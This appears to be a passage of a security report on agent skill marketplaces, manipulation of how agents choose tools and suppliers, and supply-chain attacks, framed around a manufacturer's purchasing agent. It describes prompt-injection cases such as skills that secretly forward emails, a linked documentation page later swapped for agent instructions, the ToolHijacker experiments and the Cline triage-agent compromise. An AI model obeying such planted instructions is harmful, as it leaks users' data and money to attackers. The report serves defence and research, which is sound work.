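| Execution | The framework puts the instructions in the model's context and runs any scripts | The company, through its own isolation, network rules and approval steps |
| Update | The developer changes the folder, or a web page it links to | The marketplace, if it scans the folder again; usually nobody for the web page |

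The marketplace examines a skill's folder without knowing which agent will use it, and the user, who does know, may never read the folder. Some directories don't examine it either, including two studied in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which listed skills from GitHub without enforcing any vetting.

### Why a skill differs from an ordinary package

An ordinary software package does harm when a computer runs its code, and its documentation only explains that code to people. A skill's documentation can itself do harm because an agent acts on it. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) points out that a harmful command can be written entirely in natural language, which the agent can obey without running any of the skill's code. For example, one false sentence about delivery times in the quote-comparison skill could steer every order to the same supplier.

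Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already signed in to, without having to break in. For the purchasing agent, those accounts include the payment system.

Studies disagree on how much of the harm in malicious skills is in text rather than code. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful features were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in scripts. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 62% of malicious skills contained no malicious code. But Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found malicious code in every skill they confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91%.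 Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as code, because SKILL.md can contain a command for the agent to run, which researchers may classify as either text or code.

### Three measurements of malicious skills

| Study | Sample | Method | What counts as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two directories, January 2026 | Automated search for suspicious patterns, then test runs and review by two researchers | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | 157 skills |
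| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026 | Automated scan, then manual review of some flagged skills | Confirmed malware, data theft or similar | 76 skills |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 skills submitted to its service, reported in October 2026 | VirusTotal's own automated analysis | An instruction or code that the analysis flags as malicious | 6,637 skills |

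The first rate is about 0.16% (157 of 98,380 skills). The second is about 1.9% (76 of 3,984), which is about twelve times as high. VirusTotal's figures give a rate of 18.5%.

The samples came from different places, so these rates don't show that skills became more dangerous during 2026. Liu and colleagues collected theirs from general directories in January, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned ClawHub just after attackers had flooded it. VirusTotal's sample depends on what people and marketplaces submit, and people often submit a file because they already suspect it.

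Repeated uploads also affect the counts. A single actor published 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, and without those 85 the rate would fall to about 0.07%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted copies under a new name or author as separate skills, and found one publisher with more than 40 similar skills.

Both lower figures are also minimums. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical security issues in 534 skills but didn't have time to review every flagged skill by hand. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers containing fake passwords, but stopped each run after 60 seconds. When they later checked a tenth of the 4,130 skills they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% of this sample were attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated in time.

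If the sample is representative, the missed attacks alone would add about 78 skills and raise the paper's headline rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger were also malicious, the rate would be about 4%. The paper doesn't report how many of the triggers were malicious, so its headline rate is much less certain than the sample size suggests.

The definition of "malicious" matters at least as much. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found malicious behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February, nine times the rate Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found on ClawHub at about the same time. Some skills are dangerous only because their developers were careless. Socket, a software security company, notes that VirusTotal itself made this point about the skills flagged early in the year.

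The chance that the manufacturer's next skill is malicious also depends on where the company looks and how it chooses, so none of these rates measures it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but by July malicious skills were on that marketplace's trending list.

### Skills that steal data and skills that redirect the agent

Liu and colleagues divide malicious skills into two main types. Of the 157 skills, 110 were Data Thieves, which download and run outside scripts, typically to collect passwords and access tokens and send them to the attacker. Another 16 were Agent Hijackers, which use instructions that override the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules. Eight skills used both techniques, and the other 23 used neither.

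The largest group of Data Thieves was 85 skills from one actor, each impersonating a different brand. They shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the computer. One Agent Hijacker was presented as an email helper, but it contained instructions for the agent to send a copy of every message to an outsider without telling the user.

The two types need different defences. Outbound network rules could stop a thief's script from sending out the payment token, but they wouldn't stop the email skill, because the purchasing agent has to send email.

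Only eight skills both ran outside scripts and overrode instructions, while about 18 would be expected to if the two techniques were independent. This is weaker evidence that attackers specialise in one type than it appears, because at least 83 of the 85 brand-impersonating skills ran outside scripts. If none of those 85 also overrode instructions, about 11 of the remaining 72 skills would be expected to combine the techniques by chance, which isn't far from eight.

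### The wave on ClawHub

Attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub while OpenClaw was first becoming popular. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports 28 published between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and installed programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. They all used the same control server, which suggests a single group was behind them.

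Most of the deception targeted people. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes convincing documentation with instructions to install a companion program called AuthTool, which was the malware. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review the large number of submissions.

Removing individual skills didn't end the campaign. ClawHub took down one fake management tool on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant with a slightly different name that already had nearly 100 installations. ClawHub then added VirusTotal's scanning, but in June *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills there, including two that stole data from Macs. In July, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer,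 2026) reported that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

### Clones that turned harmful later

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers on skills.sh got past early checks by copying existing skills under similar names and at first adding nothing harmful. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers changed them to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

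The security company Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs on its public counters. That total adds up the counters of separate skills, so one person who installed six of them would count six times. Attackers can also inflate such counters. Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack affected.

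Someone reviewing these clones early on could have read every line and correctly found them harmless. Scanning them again after each update might have caught the change, because by then the harmful instructions were in the skill itself.

### The AIR test

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill can become harmful without changing. It built a skill that offered to create web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill told the agent to install the Stitch software by following a documentation page at an address AIR controlled.

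The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) reports how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and then advertised it on Instagram. At first, the skill's link led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

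A review can judge at most the skill's folder and the linked page's content at that time, and the scanners AIR tried judged only the folder. An agent that uses the skill later acts on the folder and whatever the page contains by then, and nothing prevents the page from changing after the review. Fixing the skill to a reviewed version keeps the folder the same but doesn't affect the page.

AIR's account of its method is more reliable than its figures for reach. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the proposal, its review and the file on GitHub, where the file was still available in September. Hoppe found no malicious line in it. The file told agents to follow current documentation, which is good practice for new software, and its only fault was that it gave the wrong address for that documentation.

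AIR, which sells protection against such skills, is the only source for the claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, that some belonged to corporate accounts, and that AIR could have taken full control of the agents. It is also the only source for its count of public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources. SiliconANGLE reports that count as more than 17,800, with 6.7 million installations.

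In a scan of ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills relied on outside content that could control the agent, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Harmless skills do this too. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, regularly fetched new instructions from Moltbook's website. The researchers warn that this let the site's operator hijack the agents of all 1.5 million users. Anyone who broke into the website could presumably have done the same.

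### How much scanning catches

Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It made four skills, three of them in under an hour. An attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes, because a scanner returns the same kind of result to everyone.

Real attackers often make less effort. A simple comparison with known malicious skills would have caught the 85 that shared 26 lines. VirusTotal found that only 90 of its 6,637 malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid their instructions from human readers, for example in parts of the file that a web page doesn't display. A careful reader could have seen the harmful part in most of the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical warning until a person has reviewed it.

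The team reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But it found those skills by reviewing what its scanner flagged, so this rate gives little information about malicious skills the detectors missed.

False alarms make manual review time-consuming. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's free scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. None of its 276 serious warnings were about anything malicious, and 269 were wrong. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had written as a test. They had switched off its language-model analysis, and using it might have changed both results.

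Legitimate skills can also look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for Office documents load compiled code into another program, which would be a strong warning sign in a skill from an unknown developer. Scanners also disagree. The Next Web cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, provides scan results for 67,453 skill versions, which should help researchers study these disagreements.

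### Verified publishers and declared permissions

Publisher verification confirms who released a skill. It would have made the 85 brand impersonations much harder, as long as users looked for the verification mark. It would also help against copies like the one Liu and colleagues found, which matched a legitimate presentation skill except for three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. NVIDIA already has a scheme for verified skills.

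A verified publisher can still make a mistake, lose control of an account or turn dishonest. Being in a trusted collection doesn't necessarily make a skill trustworthy either. AIR's skill appeared in a respected collection because the collection's maintainers accepted an outsider's contribution.

Declared permissions limit what a skill can do if the framework enforces them. The quote-comparison skill needs only to read quotes and return a table. A request for permission to make payments, send email, write to memory or contact the internet would be a reason to reject the skill.

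Isolation can enforce these limits on the skill's script, but not on its instructions, which enter the model's context. The framework should therefore compare quotes in a separate session without the payment tool and pass only the resulting table to the main agent.

Permissions don't stop an attack that uses access the skill needs. The malicious email skill would have truthfully declared that it sends email. The quote-comparison skill could rank a dishonest supplier first without exceeding its permissions.

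### Scanning again and removing what is found

Rescanning a skill after every update would help against clones like those on skills.sh, but not when only a linked page changes, because the marketplace receives no update to scan. The marketplace could check linked pages on a schedule, but ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* warns that a developer can make a skill harmful for a day and then change it back. A weekly check would have a one in seven chance of catching a page that is harmful for one day at a random time. An attacker could also show the scanner a different page.

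The manufacturer can deal with this more reliably by refusing skills that take instructions from outside pages, or by saving a reviewed copy of the page with the skill. Its network rules should then block the original address.

Directories can remove malicious skills quickly once someone reports them. After Liu and colleagues reported their 157 malicious skills, the directories removed 147 (93.6%) within 30 days. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation of their judgments, but it is weaker evidence than that because the directories may simply have trusted the report.

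The 30 days also began with the report, when the skills could already have been available for up to three months. The figure therefore measures how directories respond to a detailed list from researchers, not how quickly they find malicious skills themselves or how many people installed one before its removal.

Taking down a listing doesn't remove the copies people have installed. Vercel and Microsoft removed the clones that Zenity reported, but TechRadar notes that users still had to delete their own copies. A company can do that only if it knows which skills its staff use, and Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* says most organisations don't know this.

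Deleting the skill may not be enough either. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does in later sessions. Some write to the agent's memory or configuration files, and those changes can remain after the skill is deleted. If the quote-comparison skill turned out to be malicious, the manufacturer would have to delete it, restore the agent's memory and settings to their state before the installation, replace every token the skill could have accessed, and check all payments made since the installation.

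Trail of Bits advises avoiding public marketplaces and using a small, reviewed collection, which is sound advice for an agent that handles payments. Comparing quotes is also simple enough that the purchasing staff could write the instructions themselves, as Hoppe recommends.

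## Manipulating rankings, ratings and agents' choices

Suppose a marketplace offers five skills for comparing suppliers' quotes, none of which contains malware. One skill's author also owns a bearing company, and the skill ranks that company's quotes a little too high. The skill harms only users who pick it over the other four, so its author has a reason to influence that choice.

An employee browsing the marketplace sees a name, a download count and a star rating, while an agent choosing its own tool relies on the descriptions a search returns and the order they appear in. Attackers have already used look-alike names and popular-looking listings against people, but most of the evidence about steering agents' choices comes from experiments.

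### Names, download counts and ratings

A look-alike name, such as those of the skills.sh clones, catches someone who half remembers a recommendation.

Download counts are easy to inflate because a program can download a free skill thousands of times. If the marketplace counts each account only once, the seller needs many accounts. Using many accounts to pose as many users is called a Sybil attack, and it works against any system that treats every account as a separate person, including star ratings.

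Take a listing with 40 ratings that average 3.5 stars, and a rival at 4.5. The 40 ratings add up to 140 stars, so after n false five-star ratings the average is:

(140 + 5n) / (40 + n)

This exceeds 4.5 when n is more than 80, so the seller needs 81 false ratings. The marketplace can raise that number by giving less weight to ratings from accounts that haven't verifiably used the skill.

| How the marketplace counts ratings | False ratings needed from accounts without verified use |
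|---|---|
| All ratings count equally | 81 |
| Unverified ratings count a tenth; all 40 honest raters are verified | 801 |
| Unverified ratings count a tenth; only 20 of the 40 are verified | 441 |
| Unverified ratings don't count | No number is enough |

The third row assumes that verified and unverified honest raters give the same average rating. Weighting protects a listing less when few of its honest raters are verified, because it also reduces the influence of the unverified honest ones.

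Lowering the rival's rating takes fewer accounts. If the rival also has 40 ratings, 17 false one-star ratings lower its average from 4.5 to just below 3.5. Huang counts both false praise and attacks on a legitimate agent's reputation as marketplace manipulation.

### How a search ranks the listings

A seller can also alter a listing's text so that it appears in more searches. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this on copies of 100 real ClawHub skills. They added about 20 tokens to each skill's instruction file, chosen to bring the file's vector closer to that of a likely query. The altered skills ranked in the top three 56% of the time against the 20 leading skills in their category, compared with about 14% for a random ranking.

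That test ignored popularity, so the researchers also used a formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + vector similarity + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

If the logarithm is natural, going from no downloads to 579, the average in the sample of ClawHub skills, adds 0.51 to the score. Increasing downloads tenfold from there adds only another 0.18. The first few hundred false downloads therefore raise the score far more than the next few thousand.

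Altered skills with an average download count beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Altered versions of brand-new skills, which had no downloads, won 94% of the time at launch but 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing versions had gained downloads by then. Saha and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of the ranking system, so the results don't show that anyone has manipulated ClawHub's search this way.

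### Descriptions that attract an agent

After the search returns several tools, the model has to pick one. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing. When the tools also had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. The researchers ran every later test in both orders to cancel out this bias.

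When one of the two descriptions was given an extra sentence praising the tool and urging its use, GPT-4.1 used that tool more than seven times as often as the otherwise identical one. A combination of edits, including claims about popularity and maintenance, raised the ratio to 12 to 1. GPT-4.1 still completed about 80% of the tasks correctly, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

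*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used real tools, five for each task. A language model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description based on how often the target model picked it. The tool's share of use rose from about 20% to 81.6% with DeepSeek's model, but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1. A fixed paragraph of praise, the same for every tool, did better than this automated search on five of the six models, which suggests that a dishonest seller doesn't need much skill.

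*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called ToolHijacker under the hardest conditions for the attacker. The researchers planted one tool among 9,650 genuine ones. They had no access to the tool library, the search system or the target model, so they developed the tool's description on an imitation of the whole system. GPT-4o chose the planted tool 85% of the time.

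The attack's tool description had two parts, one to get the tool into the search results and one to make the model select it. In a separate test on one task, the first part alone put the tool in the results every time, but GPT-4o chose it in only 5% of cases. GPT-4o chose it in 63% of cases with the second part alone and in 99% with both. A filter that looks for unnatural wording missed 86% of the descriptions that a language model had written for the attack.

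Newer models can also be influenced this way. Saha and colleagues added one sentence to a skill's description and offered the agent both versions. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemma 4, chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials on average. Exaggerated claims of ability and direct urging worked best. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to influence.

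### Agents that buy

Choosing a supplier differs from choosing a tool because the agent can ask questions and compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The score for a purchase was its value to the customer minus the price, and the value was zero if any required item or amenity was missing.

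The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. The paper reports that being first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times, although the smallest was 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. If the purchasing agent behaves like this, a supplier whose software answers in a second could win the sale over a cheaper supplier that takes a minute.

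When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might profit from this by filling the results with dozens of near-identical listings.

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses fake awards, fake reviews or prompt injections. GPT-4o and two small open models paid these businesses more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a model that resists false claims may still fail to compare offers.

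Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated what each signal on a shopping page is worth to a seller. AI agents picked one of eight products in a mock shop while the researchers randomly varied position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price without making the product less attractive to the agent.

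| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | About 33% | 67% | About 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

These estimates suggest that false ratings aimed at agents can be lucrative. Forty false five-star ratings lift a product with 200 ratings from 4.4 to 4.5, and with GPT-4.1 as the buyer that could be worth a price rise of two-thirds. The estimates come from a statistical model of choices on a single page, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

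Sellers can influence buying agents without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. In a quarter of the tests, this significantly raised the product's share of purchases, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. If this counts as an attack, so does most advertising, but the buyer can still end up with a worse product.

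In October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on individual claims. They showed a model two matched products, added a claim to one and raised its price step by step. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim at a price premium of g, the claim is worth:

the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

For headphones, GPT-4o would pay 21.4% more for a product described as the top seller with over 100,000 customers, and 19.8% more for one described as recommended by experts. It would pay only 1.6% more for one with a warning that few were left, although it chose that product 95% of the time when prices were equal. The Claude Sonnet model in the study would pay 8.0% more for the top seller and 1.6% more for the expert-recommended product. The models tested are mostly older, and each product category had only six pairs.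 The researchers treated the claims as true, but a buying agent that sees only the listing can't check them.

The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations in assistants' memories tried to get the same result as these sellers, but from real assistants. Buecheler and colleagues also cite an experiment in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

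### Registries, false abilities and charges

A registry is the directory in which agents look up other agents and tools. Huang distinguishes tampering with its entries from manipulating the search that finds them. If an attacker changes the address in a genuine supplier's entry, even an agent that compares every offer perfectly will contact the wrong party. An attacker who manipulates the search leaves the entries intact but hides the genuine supplier on a later page of results.

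The registry's operator can also abuse its position. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price with the most price-sensitive models, but 14.0% with GPT-4o mini. An operator could sell the first listing to a vendor without telling buyers.

False claims about a skill's abilities can do harm even when the seller means well. A seller might say that a comparison skill handles quotes in any currency when it ignores exchange rates. An agent would then choose the skill to compare quotes in different currencies, and the resulting table would be wrong but look normal.

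Sellers could set prices that exploit automated buyers. Suppose a tool server charges €0.05 for each price lookup and keeps returning "try again later". A person would give up within minutes, but an agent that retries every second for eight hours makes 28,800 calls and runs up a bill of €1,440. A supplier's agent could also ask the purchasing agent for its budget and then quote just below it.

Huang lists price manipulation as a threat but gives no cases. The closest evidence is 2025 research, cited in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), in which negotiating agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

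### Which remedies hold up

Randomising the order of the options stops a seller from buying a permanent advantage, but the agent may still take whichever comes first. Telling it to ignore position didn't help much in Allouah and colleagues' tests. The framework could instead hold back all quotes until a deadline, run the comparison in several orders and, if the winner changes, ask an employee to decide. For ball bearings, it is simpler to have the agent extract the prices and delivery dates and let ordinary software sort them, without considering the suppliers' claims.

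Where descriptions do matter, rewriting them in neutral language removes some of their influence. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing every tool's description made agents spread their choices more evenly. However, paraphrasing doesn't show whether a claim is true. Faghih and colleagues argue that training models to resist persuasive wording can't fully solve the problem either, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of how each tool has performed for others, collected by a trusted third party or agreed on by many participants.

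Such a record is effectively a rating system, so a Sybil attack could corrupt it. The manufacturer can avoid this by testing the candidates itself on old quotes with known answers. To distinguish a skill that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90%, it must test each on about 220 quotes, which makes the expected difference twice its standard error. That effort is reasonable for a skill the company will use every day, but too much for one it needs once. A seller can also change the skill after the test.

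Marketplaces can make accounts harder to create, for example by requiring a deposit or proof of business registration. If each account costs €20, the 81 false ratings would cost €1,620. An honest user pays only once, but even €20 would keep many people from rating a free skill.

Tying reputation to completed transactions has a similar effect, but sellers can get around it by buying from themselves. On a €10 service with a 20% commission, a seller who controls the buyers' accounts gets €8 of each payment back. The 81 verified ratings then cost €162, a small sum for someone hoping to divert a €19,000 payment. If the skill is free, verified use costs a fraudster almost nothing. Marketplaces therefore also need to look for groups of buyers who share a payment card or rate only one seller.

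Spending limits work even when the agent has chosen badly. A cap of €5 per order on lookup charges would have stopped the retrying agent after 100 calls. The framework has to enforce the cap, and the agent shouldn't reveal it to suppliers. Limits don't prevent a supplier from adding 10% to every €5,000 order, because each payment stays far below the agent's €20,000 maximum. Someone in the purchasing department has to compare what the company pays with what other suppliers charge to find the overcharge.

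## Supply-chain compromise from a single component

Suppose the manufacturer has picked a quote-comparison skill from an honest author. The skill's script uses a free package to read spreadsheets, and an attacker takes over the account of the volunteer who maintains that package. The package's next update installs the attacker's code on the manufacturer's server, even though the skill's author has changed nothing.

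### What the purchasing agent depends on

A dependency graph shows which components rely on which others. A simplified version for the purchasing agent looks like this:

```
purchasing agent
├── container image
│   ├── base operating-system image
│   └── agent framework
│       └── packages
│           └── packages that those packages need
├── build tools (tests, vulnerability scanner)
├── MCP servers (accounts, payments)
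│   └── packages
├── plugins and skills (quote comparison)
│   └── packages
├── invoice model file
│   └── base model and fine-tuning data
└── commercial model, run by its provider
```

Trust is transitive in this graph. The manufacturer trusts the skill and the skill runs the spreadsheet package, so anyone who can change the package can run code with the skill's access. A build tool can also compromise the agent, even though it isn't part of the finished product. It runs in the build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish software, so a malicious one can alter everything the pipeline produces and read any credentials the pipeline holds.

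When a system depends on many components, a bad release somewhere is quite likely. With 300 components, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a bad release in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Real components aren't independent. Many share maintainers and build tools, so bad releases tend to cluster.

Automatic updates determine how far a bad release spreads before someone withdraws it. If a release stays up for h hours and each machine checks for updates at a random time once every T hours, a share h/T of the machines will install it. A release that stays up for eight hours would therefore reach a third of the machines that check daily.

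Turning off updates would leave known flaws unfixed, so delaying them is better. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now makes its update tool, Dependabot, wait three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes (GitHub, 2026). The delay helps only if someone finds a problem with the new version in that time.

AI agents also add components themselves. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the security company Bloom measured agents installing about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. The article also gives a rate of two to three a day for developer machines, or only 60 to 90 a month. The figure of 350 probably counts about five agents per machine, each installing two to three packages a day.

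### How an issue title could lead to a bad Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The agent ran on Claude and had permission to execute commands, so a stranger could write an issue title that got it to run a command on one of the project's build machines.

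Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection*. The triage agent had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache of saved files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal its publishing tokens. The attacker could also use those tokens to publish ordinary releases.

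Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

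At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only change apart from the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, the legitimate agent framework. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. This isn't the number of people affected, since one person or automated system can download a package repeatedly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

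| Link in the chain | Layers crossed | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the triage agent | Ecosystem to framework | Let only trusted contributors trigger the agent |
| The agent runs a command | Framework to infrastructure | Give it read-only tools and no command line |
| The command alters the shared cache | Within infrastructure | Make the cache read-only for jobs that strangers can trigger |
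| The nightly job loads the cache and exposes its tokens | Infrastructure to identity | Use no cache in jobs that hold publishing tokens |
| A nightly token can publish ordinary releases | Within identity | Publish nightly versions as a separate package with its own token |
| The token survives the clean-up | Within identity | Check that npm refuses the old token |
| npm accepts version 2.3.0 | Identity to ecosystem | Hold each release until a maintainer approves it with a second sign-in factor |
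| Users' machines run the added script | Ecosystem to infrastructure | Block installation scripts by default |

The first two links are probable but unproven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he couldn't establish that they got in through the triage agent. The evidence for the later links is stronger, because Cline confirmed that it had left the token active and that the intruder used it.

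The simplest control would have been to remove the agent's command-line access, which it didn't need to label bug reports. GitHub introduced the read-only cache, approval of held releases and the change to installation scripts only between May and July 2026. Dependabot's three-day delay, also introduced in July, would have outlasted a release that was available for eight hours, but it doesn't protect someone who installs the latest version by hand.

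### Trivy, LiteLLM and postmark-mcp

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities and that many projects run in their build pipelines. Using stolen credentials, they published a malicious release and redirected almost all the version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to code that collected secrets. A tag is a name that a maintainer can move to different code, so pipelines that requested a familiar version received the attackers' code. As at Cline, the maintainers had responded to an earlier break-in but had not cut off all the intruders' access.

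LiteLLM, the gateway that holds companies' keys for many model providers, used Trivy in its pipeline. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious LiteLLM versions, and its developers blamed the Trivy compromise for the theft of their publishing credentials. In one version, the harmful code ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. A manufacturer that had never installed Trivy could therefore have lost its model keys because of the Trivy compromise.

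The publisher of the postmark-mcp server was the attacker, so stronger protection for the publisher's account would have made no difference. The publisher copied the code of a legitimate server for sending email and released 15 harmless versions on npm. In September 2025, the next version began secretly sending the publisher a copy of every email. If the purchasing agent had used this server, each message to a supplier would have exposed confidential prices, and the copies would have left through the normal email service.

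### Coding agents in build pipelines

Cline's maintainers had given their triage agent unusually broad permissions, but findings presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 suggest that agents with default settings are vulnerable too. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security stole pipeline secrets from Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own code repositories, where the agents used those settings. A single issue from an untrusted user could be enough to start such an attack, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026).

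These demonstrations by a researcher show that a project can be vulnerable without changing any settings. They don't measure how often criminals use the method.

A safer pipeline separates reading from publishing. One job, with no access to secrets, a command line or a shared cache, lets the agent read the issue and return a label from a fixed list. An ordinary program checks that the label is on the list and applies it. A hostile issue can still get the wrong label, but it can't reach the publishing token. GitHub's network firewall for pipelines could help detect secrets being stolen, although the July preview recorded outbound traffic but didn't yet block it.

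### What provenance controls prove

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a component, from what source and by what process. Several controls supply part of this evidence.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The company requested a particular version | That the registry or repository supplied the expected code |
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | That the earlier file was harmless |
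| Signature | Someone with the signing key signed this file | That the signer was honest, or that nobody had stolen the key |
| Build attestation | Which source and build process produced the file | That anyone authorised the build, or that the source was harmless |
| Bill of materials | Which components the maker listed | That the list is complete and the components are safe |

A hash has to cover the entire package, as the Cline case shows. The main program in version 2.3.0 was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, so its hash matched. The added script was in a separate file that describes the package and specifies what npm runs during installation.

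A build attestation adds information about the file's origin. If H(P) is the hash of package P and k is the signing key, a simplified attestation is:

A = Sign(k, H(P), repository, commit, build job)

The installer can check the signature but still has to decide which repositories, commits (saved states of the source code) and jobs to accept.

In June 2026, attackers published malicious packages under Red Hat's name with valid attestations. Proulx (2026) explains that npm accepted a build job from any branch of the repository, as long as the job had the right filename. The attestations correctly recorded that the builds came from a throwaway branch, but nobody checked the branch.

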